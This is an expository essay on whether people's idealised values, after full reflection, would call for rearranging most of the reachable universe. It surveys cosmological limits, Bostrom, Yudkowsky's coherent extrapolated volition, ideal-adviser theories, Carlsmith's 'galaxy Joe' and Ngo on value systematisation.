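# Whether human values, on full reflection, would call for remaking the universe, and whether such idealised values are stable

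## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Philosophers and writers on the long-term future disagree about what people would want to do with the universe if they could think the question through. Some hold that almost anyone with full information, far more wisdom and the power to act would want to rearrange most of the matter and energy within reach to serve what they value. Others doubt this, suspecting that reflection would lead different people to different conclusions, or that people would abandon their conclusions if they kept reflecting. The dispute draws on metaethics (the study of what value is and where it comes from), decision theory, cosmology and psychology. Much of the recent writing comes from people concerned with artificial intelligence, who expect powerful machines to enable someone to make decisions on this scale.

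Marta is an ordinary person who drives a bus, has two children, sings in a choir and gives a little to charity. She wants her children to do well, hates cruelty, likes forests and would be sorry to see a language die out, but she has never formed a view about galaxies. Suppose she could learn any fact, think for as long as she liked without tiring, and then decide what happens to every galaxy reachable from Earth. What would she do with them, and would she still stand by her decision after another thousand years of thought?

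### What lies within reach

Physics limits what Marta could decide about. The future light cone of an event is the region of space and time that something leaving the event could reach at or below the speed of light. Writers on the long-term future use "the lightcone" loosely, for everything our descendants could affect. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) proposes the name "affectable universe" for the part of space that our future light cone will eventually take in. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe today lie inside it.

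The limit comes from the expansion of space. In the standard cosmological model that expansion is accelerating, so a ray of light makes less and less headway against the background of galaxies, and the total distance it can ever cover is finite. Ord measures distance by where the galaxies are now. On that measure a ray that left here at the Big Bang could never get further than 62.9 billion light years. Light has already had time to cover 46.4 billion of those, which is the radius of the observable universe. The remainder is the radius of the affectable universe:

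62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years.

The region we can still reach shrinks by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* gives nearly the same boundary as Ord. It classes galaxies with a redshift above 1.69 as unreachable, while Ord's figure is 1.8. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of space, and it is greater for more distant galaxies. Ord cautions that the analysis would need to be redone if the expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

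The three galaxies that slip out of reach each year are about one part in 5 billion of the total, so a short delay would lose little. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. It would take some 150 billion years before our descendants could reach only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound to our own by gravity. Speed of travel matters much more than the date of departure. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far as light, and so reach a thousandth of the volume, or roughly 20 million galaxies instead of 20 billion.

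### Which outcomes count as drastic

Marta has more options than "everything" and "nothing". It helps to sort them into four grades.

| Outcome | What happens | Drastic? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing touched | People stay on Earth, and the galaxies go on as they would have without us | No |
| A few systems settled | People improve life on Earth and perhaps around some nearby stars | No |
| Most resources in use, for many purposes | Different communities put most of the reachable matter and energy to uses of their own choosing | Yes |
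| One optimal pattern | Someone works out the best possible arrangement of matter and repeats it everywhere | Yes |

Drastic reconfiguration, then, means putting most of the reachable matter and energy to deliberately chosen uses. It does not have to be uniform.

The second grade can be a very good world. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, with war over and the natural world restored. Such a society would still leave almost all of the lightcone untouched. On Ord's extension of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use, a civilisation that captured all the light of the Sun would have about 4×10^26 watts, and one that captured all the light of the affectable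 universe would have about 4×10^46. A society running on a thousand suns would therefore use one part in 10^17 of the available power. The exact threshold for "most" does not matter here, because the modest outcomes fall far below it.

A drastic reconfiguration need not be a good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions people who might spend their resources on endless temples to a favoured god. If the temples took up most of the reachable galaxies, that would be a drastic reconfiguration, whatever anyone else thought of it. Sending a probe to every galaxy merely to stop others from building there would not be, because the probes would rearrange almost nothing.

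### Where the claim comes from

The modern discussion owes a good deal to *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). The paper counts the unused energy of stars shining on empty space as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could have used it to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters that contains our galaxy, which he takes to hold about 10^13 stars. If each star could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17 per second, the supercluster could run about 10^38 minds at once. At roughly a century per life, every century of delay in using this energy forgoes about 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who distrust simulated minds, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological people per star and still gets more than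 10^13 lives per second.

These figures assume technology that nobody has built, and Bostrom cares only that they are huge. They also cover only the Virgo Supercluster, which, going by Ord's count of stars, holds at most about a hundred-millionth of what is within reach. Bostrom chose this region partly because the larger the region, the less certain anyone can be that no other civilisation will reach parts of it first.

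Bostrom concluded that making sure humanity eventually colonises space matters more than doing it quickly. A civilisation that destroys itself loses everything, whereas delay loses only a small fraction, so he reckoned that cutting the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Ord later calculated that it would take a delay of about 50 million years to lose 1%.) Bostrom wrote for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being in them, but he argued that many others should agree. A person might value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness. She might also value variety, and think that each additional person adds less of it. He thought the conclusion would still hold as long as some significant part of what she values keeps adding up as the number of lives grows.

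With that last step, the argument nearly applies to Marta. But in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom examines what certain moral views imply and doesn't address whether Marta would come to hold such a view if she thought for long enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the worth of the future depends on human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", quotes Yudkowsky's view that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so that leaving out one ingredient could spoil the whole. He hopes the future will follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, an ideal he named coherent extrapolated volition.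 In his main scenario, some powerful agent transforms the galaxies in any case, and the open question is whose values it serves. He does not regret the transformation itself, and Carlsmith writes that Yudkowsky "wants to eat the galaxies".

Carlsmith also puts the idea most bluntly. In his scenario, an agent becomes superintelligent, irons out its motivations into a consistent utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a score), and rearranges all the matter and energy it can reach into the configuration with the highest score. He then asks how much you would, on reflection, value the result. The agent could be an AI, an alien species, a dictator or a neighbour. Carlsmith thinks people should be wary of dwelling on the question, and he asks it mainly to show how demanding the standard is. If Marta is both the agent and the judge, it becomes the question at issue here in its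 most extreme form, since Carlsmith's agent goes straight to the last row of the table.

### The argument in six premises

The argument from a bus driver's concerns to a rearranged universe takes several steps, and anyone defending the claim needs all of the following.

1. There is an idealised version of Marta whose preferences speak for Marta herself.
2. Reflection turns her mixed values into one consistent ranking of outcomes.
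3. That ranking favours using ever more resources.
4. Nothing else she values holds her back.
5. Further reflection would not undo the result.
6. For humanity as a whole, different people's results agree.

Premises 1 to 5 together imply that Marta, on full reflection, would want a drastic reconfiguration of the lightcone and would keep wanting it. Premise 6 extends that conclusion to everyone.

Premise 1 needs an idealisation procedure, a specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning or character before asking what they prefer. One procedure might give Marta all the relevant facts and change nothing else, while another might also make her more patient or sympathetic. The hypothetical person who results is her idealised self. Some philosophers go further and hold that what is valuable relative to Marta is whatever her idealised self would value, and that it is valuable because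 that self would value it. This view is called idealising subjectivism. One can accept premise 1 without it, for instance by thinking that the idealised Marta is a better judge of things that matter whether or not she values them.

Marta's current preferences are a jumble. She would rescue a dog from a cruel owner and she feels uneasy about battery hens, but she has never connected the two. On reflection, she might come to see both as instances of a general objection to suffering. Value systematisation is this process of coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Premise 2 requires the process to continue until a person's preferences are coherent, meaning that they fit together as one consistent ranking of both risky and certain options. The idealised Marta would need a settled answer, for example, on whether to give up a safe and pleasant future on Earth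 for an even chance of one that fills a galaxy.

With premise 3 the size of the universe enters the argument. Some of Marta's values are satiable, meaning that limited resources could meet them almost completely. Her wish for her children to live comfortably is like this: one planet would be plenty. A linear value is one for which twice the resources yield twice the good, without limit. If she cares that there should be happy lives, and thinks that each new one counts for as much as the last, her concern is linear. *Beyond Existential Risk* sets out, before criticising it, an argument that a linear value will take almost everything even if it is weak. Write a person's utility as

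U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. The function f flattens out as x grows, while g keeps rising at a steady or nearly steady rate. For someone with a modest income, the next unit of money does more good in f, so she spends it on herself. As she gets richer, f flattens until the next unit does more in g, and from then on every further unit goes there. A person with the resources of billions of galaxies would pass that point almost at once. The paper notes that the linear part need not be moral, since someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps.

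The formula has only two terms, and Marta may care about things that fit neither. She might want wild places left alone, believe that the stars are not hers to use, or distrust any plan too large for anyone to check. Premise 4 covers all of these concerns. It could be true because, on reflection, she has no such concerns, because they are too weak to matter, or because she can satisfy them with few resources. If keeping one galaxy in every thousand wild were enough for her love of wilderness, the other 999 would still be available.

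Marta's reflective endpoint, if she has one, is the set of values she would hold once further reflection stopped changing them. Values are reflectively stable if their holder would keep them after thinking them over, even when able to change them. Premise 5 is the claim that Marta's reflective endpoint includes the wish for a drastic reconfiguration. The premise could fail if her values never settled. A different difficulty is that the result of reflection may be path-dependent, meaning that it varies with the order or circumstances of the reflection. Marta might reach one firm conclusion if she read the philosophers before having children and another, equally firm, if she read them afterwards.

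A later change of mind would come too late for some galaxies. Suppose Marta sends out ships at close to the speed of light and changes her mind a billion years later. Ord's figures imply that about a fifth of the galaxies within reach today would by then be too far away for any message from her to reach. Ships already on their way to them would carry out the old plan.

Premise 6 is about convergence, which means that different people's reflection ends in the same or nearly the same values. It requires more than a shared desire for large-scale change. If Marta's reflection leads her to want galaxies full of choirs, and her neighbour's leads to a wish for galaxies full of silent monasteries, both want a drastic reconfiguration, but neither wants the other's.

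### Preferring and doing, one person and everyone

All six premises concern what people would prefer, which may differ from what they would do. Marta might think a universe full of flourishing lives far better than an empty one and still refuse to bring it about on her own authority, because nobody chose her to decide or because she had promised not to. These scruples concern her own conduct, so they can stop her from acting without changing how she ranks the outcomes. Conversely, someone who would rather leave the galaxies empty might set out to occupy them because she feared that someone crueller would get there first.

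Preferring the whole lightcone doesn't make settling it urgent, either. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the quality of what a civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. A reflective Marta who accepted every premise could therefore spend a million years checking her reasoning and lose very little. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, as one way to prevent irreversible choices from being made too early.

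The claim about humanity has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that nearly everyone would, on reflection, want most of the universe put to some use, though they might disagree about which. This requires only that premises 1 to 5 hold for most people, but it leaves the problem of how to divide the universe among them. Dividing 10^21 stars among ten billion people would give each person a hundred billion, about as many as a large galaxy holds. But division would suit only those who are content to let their neighbours do as they please, and a person who hates cruelty may care very much about what happens in the next galaxy. The stronger version is that reflection would lead people to want the same thing, or nearly the same thing, done with all of the universe. This also requires premise 6.

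## What it means to idealise a person's preferences

Marta has no wishes about distant galaxies. A claim about what she would want done with them is about a hypothetical version of her who has learned more, thought for longer and perhaps changed in other ways. According to premise 1, some such version speaks for the actual Marta, who drives the bus. Whether she does depends on what happened to turn the actual Marta into her.

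One everyday reason to consult improved versions of people is that people can be wrong about what to want. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a philosophy blog post, makes this point against a crude relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. If that were right, nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, and nobody could improve them by thinking. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives simpler examples. A thirsty man wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns that it is poison. Someone wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the new information seems to be the reason.

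### Correcting a mistake and changing a value

Carlsmith describes eight people who seem to be mistaken about what to value. One of them, Alfred, wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, not knowing that Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he found out, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. He would still care about happy animals, and would only have learned that Doggo is not one.

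Francene's trouble is of another sort. She would rather holiday in New York than in San Francisco, in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than in New York. If she holds a ticket to New York, she will pay a little to swap it for Los Angeles, a little more to swap that for San Francisco, and more again to get back to New York, where she began, three fees poorer. Carlsmith supposes that on noticing this she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. But she could break the circle at any of its three links:

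- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles (she gives up preferring Los Angeles to New York)
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York (she gives up preferring New York to San Francisco)
- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco (she gives up preferring San Francisco to Los Angeles)

Each ranking is consistent and keeps two of her three original preferences. The lost fees give her a reason to drop one preference, but they don't determine which one.

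Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and it is not obvious why a desire about another desire should take priority. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that theories that derive a person's reasons from her desires have no grounds for favouring a desire about desires over whichever desire is stronger.

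Carlsmith thinks only one of the eight cases, Alfred's, is a straightforward mistake about how to get what one already wants. The others involve choosing between conflicting attitudes, or rejecting a desire because of where it came from. Brewer, in a working note on how values change, similarly distinguishes correcting someone's beliefs about the world from altering what she cares about at a basic level. Brewer is comfortable endorsing the first and more nervous about the second.

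Correcting Marta's beliefs would partly determine her view about the galaxies. She cares about happy lives, and she might learn that distant stars could support a great many of them. But learning astronomy wouldn't settle whether she cares about people who would never exist unless someone created them, or how much wilderness she would give up for their sake. To rank possible universes, the procedure has to treat Marta somewhat as Francene and Harriet treated themselves.

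### Observers and advisers

Ideal observer theories base right and wrong on the reactions of a knowledgeable, impartial and consistent judge. This judge represents Marta's preferences poorly, because she cares more about her own two children than about other people's and an impartial judge does not.

Ideal adviser theories start instead from the person whose good is in question. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire them. Mill proposed that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Henry Sidgwick asked what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. In 1979 Richard Brandt applied the idea to utilitarianism. As Gwern explains in *Against utilitarianism*,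 Brandt measured utility by how far the world satisfies the desires each person would have if fully informed. For the economist John Harsanyi, a person's rational wants are the preferences he would have if he had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

Peter Railton added a further step in 1986. He imagines an adviser who is an idealised version of the person being advised. The adviser is fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, makes no errors of thought, and always takes the means to his ends. Railton then asks what this adviser would want his actual self to want, because a perfectly informed person's own wants can be useless to anyone else. An all-knowing Marta doesn't need a road map, but she would want the real Marta to carry one.

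Other philosophers require less. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, such as a man's belief that the glass of petrol he is about to drink is gin. David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. The choice of condition can change what a person's idealised preferences are. Denny, another of Carlsmith's eight, knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money to the charity. Denny believes nothing false, so his idealised preference is for the piano under Williams's condition and for the donation under Lewis's.

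Most of these theories concern what is good for a person, so, as Sobel notes, they tend to count only some of the adviser's desires. Otherwise they could not account for informed self-sacrifice, in which someone knowingly wants what is worse for her. Premise 1, by contrast, covers all of Marta's preferences, including those about galaxies that will never benefit her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

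Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to the whole human species. He wanted to give a superintelligent machine a goal that did not depend on its programmers being right about morality, so he proposed that the machine work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is to have box B.

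Fred is also a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. To work out from his volition how to write the code of a benevolent AI, the machine would have to predict how years of education would change him, and different possible future Freds would write different programs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips.

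Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's volition has eight clauses. The first two cover what we would wish if we "knew more", as with Fred's diamond, and "thought faster", which also includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The third clause, being "more the people we wished we were", addresses Harriet's problem. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth clause asks what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together", because people develop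 by dealing with one another, and the person you would become alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to your volition.

The other four clauses govern the use of the result. If the extrapolation diverges because the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the machine should leave the options open. If people's wishes interfere with one another, it should weigh their strength and clarity as well as their number, so that a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a slight and confused one held by 60%. It should draw only on the desires that people would want it to draw on. Finally, the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that.

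Three measures indicate how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is high when the outcome is unpredictable or random. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a man who would refuse a banana if you gave him one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, who would readily agree with it at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one. Yudkowsky thinks that all three, as they increase, should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

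Yudkowsky's rule would require exceptionally strong agreement for an instruction to rearrange 20 billion galaxies in a particular way, because the instruction is very specific and far from most people's present thoughts. Almost at once, however, he doubted that the rule belonged in the machine's starting design. Too much caution in that design might also prevent people from replacing a bad procedure with a better one.

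### Whether one mind could compare every life

Full-information theories assume that somebody could understand the options well enough to compare them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers a woman choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Each path would make her a different person, with different loves and aversions, and a fully informed adviser would have to compare those people's lives.

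David Velleman, Don Loeb and Sobel raised related doubts between 1988 and 1995. Sobel imagines an adviser who tries to learn what each of your possible first kisses would have been like by experiencing them all. After a few, she can no longer experience another as you would have, because it would have been your first. Gwern, who reconstructs Sobel's full argument from a 1994 paper, distinguishes three cases. An adviser who doesn't live the lives may miss things that only experience reveals. One who lives them in series carries the memory of each life into the next. One who forgets each life before starting another judges each from the inside, and may reach conflicting judgements that nobody is in a position to resolve.

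Rosati's version concerns character more than memory. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach leaves you with the same tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to cultivate certain feelings or stifle them, and appreciating either life properly takes a particular sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to hard problems, not that one is impossible.

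Several philosophers have replied that the objection asks too much of the adviser. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser can know what a life is like without adopting its point of view, and Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but imprecise. Gwern replies that no moral theory can guarantee its followers against error, so it is unfair to demand a guarantee here. Norlin suggests a simpler fix, giving the adviser only the information that the person herself can take in. This avoids superhuman knowledge, but it would suit Marta badly, since she can take in far less than a decision about billions of galaxies involves. Loeb has a related worry that restricting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would make the person's good depend implausibly on when she lived.

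A rough adviser may be enough for premise 1, but she creates a problem for premise 2. A commenter on Gwern's article proposes that if some well-informed versions of you recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives are incomparable. If universes can be incomparable in the same way, the idealised Marta's ranking will have gaps. She might be certain that a galaxy of music is better than a galaxy of torture, but have no view on whether the galaxy of music is better than a galaxy of minds unlike any she has met.

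### What the improvements are for

Even if an adequate adviser is possible, we still need a reason to idealise a person's information and reasoning. David Enoch raised this problem in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*. You charge your watch's battery because you want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct, even with a flat battery. Enoch thinks idealising subjectivists are in this position. They hold that a person's responses make things valuable for her, so they can't defend information and clear thinking as ways of seeing more accurately what was already valuable.

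Sobel defends the subjectivists and reviews the justifications Enoch considers on their behalf. One is that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual desires. Enoch answers that a theorist could construct many theories with plausible verdicts, so a good theory needs more to recommend it. Another is that people treat informed desires as more authoritative, for instance by trying to imagine a choice fully before trusting their feelings about it. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He allows that a subjectivist is in a better position if she admits to revising the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this concession weakens Enoch's challenge a good deal, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton offered their theories in roughly that spirit.

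Sobel's own answer begins with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. You might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and you can see their point without knowing which flavour will win or supposing that one is truly the best. Sobel thinks the same is true of desires in general. If I badly misunderstand something I want, I want the thing as I imagine it. If I still want it once I know accurately what it is like, my desire is more truly for the thing itself.

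That is a good reason to tell Alfred about Doggo and to give Denny a more vivid sense of what malaria does, but not to make Marta more patient or to remove Harriet's malice, which might well survive an accurate picture of her colleague's misery. Sobel concedes that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it fails to forecast accurately, and the kissing example casts doubt on whether anyone could have a complete forecast. Enoch later observes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who base value on human responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

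People who believe in independent value can accept the comparison with the watch. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports James Griffin's view that it is only reasonable to desire what is good. On that view, the idealised Marta speaks for Marta because she is a more reliable judge. Subjectivists might prefer a comparison with colour. On the standard account that Norlin describes, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person in certain conditions. Someone who accepts this account can still think that some lighting is better than other lighting for judging colours. But people agree fairly well about which light to judge colours in, and they have no comparable agreement about the conditions for judging values, so someone must say what fixes those conditions.

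### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith compares people with a robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in a part of its program that anyone can inspect. An engineer could make the robot as knowledgeable and clever as she liked, then check that the instruction was still there. No one could check Marta's values this way, because they are tangled up with her beliefs, habits and moods. Requiring the idealising procedure to leave her values unchanged would not help, because an idealising subjectivist defines her values as whatever the procedure produces. Yet some procedures are plainly bad, such as hitting Marta on the head or rewiring her brain so that she wants above all to eat bricks. Carlsmith considers three things that might distinguish good procedures from bad ones: the facts, the person's present attitudes, and her idealised attitudes.

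A procedure that appeals to facts alone would give Marta full information, which would spare her mistakes like Alfred's. Carlsmith finds the idea attractive but doubts that it settles much. Part of his doubt comes from David Hume's view that you can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Marta's present knowledge doesn't settle whether she cares more about freedom or happiness, complete knowledge won't either. What she ended up valuing might also depend on the order in which she learned things.

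The facts also don't settle whether a change in someone's values is insight or manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he read it, he would think he had seen the truth about life, but now he thinks of it as brainwashing. One possible test rules out any influence that could have persuaded him of anything, such as a hypnotic speaker. The egoist novel might pass this test, because it may work only through its content. Love of one's home town would fail to some extent, since a child who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to that place instead.

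To get past these problems, theorists add further conditions, such as that the adviser be calm, empathetic or free of bias. Carlsmith asks why Marta should consult herself when she is calm rather than impassioned, and what would count as a bias about values if there were no independent truth for her to get wrong. Each condition depends on a view about what matters, and that view doesn't come from the facts.

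Perhaps Marta should consult her calm self because she now trusts it. That would make the standard her own, and Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were also draws its standard from our present attitudes. But her attitudes to procedures may conflict as much as her other attitudes do. She may admire both cool detachment and passionate commitment, and she can't resolve that conflict by following the best procedure when her attitudes disagree about which procedure is best.

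It would also let her views about method override everything else she cares about. Suppose Marta favours a method of reflection that prizes simple principles, and finds that it would lead her to stop loving her own children more than other people's. She might accept the result, or she might decide that a method with such a result was a bad one. If her present view of the method settles the matter, she can't rule out the method for that reason. Some people might also choose methods that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant forever.

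**Her idealised attitudes.** The natural correction is to use the procedure that Marta would choose if she were wiser, but to find out what that is, we must already know which procedure would make her wiser. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, since a skilful brainwasher could make her approve too.

Idealisation may also lead to an infinite regress. Suppose that what is valuable for Marta is whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies, given the same time, would endorse every step. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further set of copies to check the checkers. This is a problem if the result is supposed to be what makes things valuable for Marta, rather than just better advice than her own, because any stopping point looks arbitrary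 and a longer process might have found a mistake.

Carlsmith thinks none of this is fatal. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but there are still bald people. Very different procedures may lead to roughly similar conclusions. Even if they don't, hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him on any reasonable choice of procedure. This suggests a more modest version of premise 1, in which we needn't identify one true idealised Marta if nearly all the plausible candidates agree on the point at issue. It is harder to tell whether they would agree about putting most of the universe to use.

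### Galaxy Joe

If Carlsmith's idealised self must be fully informed, it would not look much like him, because no human brain could hold everything there is to know. So he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy and as efficient as a computer can be. Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which immensely complex patterns of light bounce among tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe warily says that it is kind of like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is "no". Carlsmith can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

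Joe has some reason to listen to Galaxy Joe, who has far more information and whose views Joe would share after going through the same process. People have also been badly wrong about what matters before, and a slaveholder might have found the case against slavery hard to follow, too. Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to reveal which of today's normal practices will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us, and he suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages could be one.

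Another argument for deferring is that it is a safe bet, but this works only for someone with no firm convictions of his own. If Joe has none, he loses by ignoring values that every good procedure would lead him to, and he loses nothing by following one procedure when they lead to different values, because no answer is then privileged. But if he is already sure that he cares about happy animals, he could lose a world of them by deferring.

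What Joe would think afterwards is weak evidence in any case, since he would also agree with his brainwashers after an effective brainwashing. Rosati objects that an adviser's preferences have no authority over a person who doesn't care about the same things. Norlin illustrates this objection with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser must feel for the friends to understand the discomfort this causes. If the woman doesn't feel for them herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would move a man who hates chocolate. Norlin thinks that whether real people would care is an empirical question.

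Beaulieu replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, and proposes to treat a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If the tactless friend already wishes she were kinder, a kinder adviser would not be alien to her. This answers Rosati in cases like the friend's and Harriet's. Galaxy Joe is more distant from the present Joe, who can't form the idea that galaxy Joe values and so can hardly have it as an ideal. A similar gap would separate Marta from any version of her that could understand a plan for the whole lightcone.

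Railton's extra step doesn't remove the difficulty either. It would if galaxy Joe were only describing his own tastes, but he is telling the present Joe what to do. Yudkowsky's measure of distance is more useful. Galaxy Joe is about as distant as an extrapolated self can be, so on Yudkowsky's rule the present Joe should take galaxy Joe's warning against the puppies seriously and give little weight to his demand for the mirror machines. It would then be sensible to build neither for now, and Ord's figures suggest that we would lose very little by waiting. Yudkowsky is stricter still about one person overriding another's preferences. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his view should stand, because people are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good.

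Brewer reports a milder form of the same unease. Moral progress so far seems good to Brewer, who still isn't sure about instantly becoming the person that years of further change would produce. Brewer notes that someone can think changes of values usually turn out well without agreeing to go through a particular process, and that slow change is generally safer than sudden change. Carlsmith also trusts idealised selves more when they have changed less. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience, and sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. The ghost is hardly cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. He starts to lose confidence in its values when he imagines it copying itself and founding a civilisation that eventually thinks in ways he can't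 follow.

Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has final authority over the person who consults it. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may reject both that self and the procedure that led to it. That he would become cruel under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, even if every plausible idealised Marta wanted the galaxies rearranged, the present Marta should treat this as strong advice that she is not obliged to take.

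Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice could be more than arbitrary if there is no standard beyond the choice itself. Another difficulty is that the present Marta doesn't choose her advisers from a neutral position. If she trusts a patient ghost and distrusts a brain the size of a galaxy, that preference comes from the same upbringing and temperament she hoped to see past by asking for advice.

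## Whether reflection makes a person a consistent maximiser

According to premise 2, reflection would turn Marta's mixed concerns into one consistent ranking of outcomes. She might find simple, general principles attractive and reinterpret her old concerns in light of them. Or she might notice that she loses things she wants because her preferences are inconsistent, and revise them to stop the losses.

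### From particular reactions to a principle

In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) compares the growth of a person's values with the growth of science. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as traits that help animals pass on their genes. Ngo thinks people do something similar with their values. A child who likes winning games may become an adult who wants to achieve something on a large scale. Someone with many separate worries about harm to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist.

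Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral reactions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This principle explains many of those reactions and gives answers in cases the reactions don't settle. But it may overturn some of the values it was supposed to organise. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

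Ngo therefore describes systematisation as a compromise between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values one already has. He thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity. If Marta cares more about keeping her present values, she may stop at a few loose principles. She may even move in the opposite direction, which Ngo calls value concretisation. For example, people who begin by valuing friendship in general often end up caring mostly about a few particular friends.

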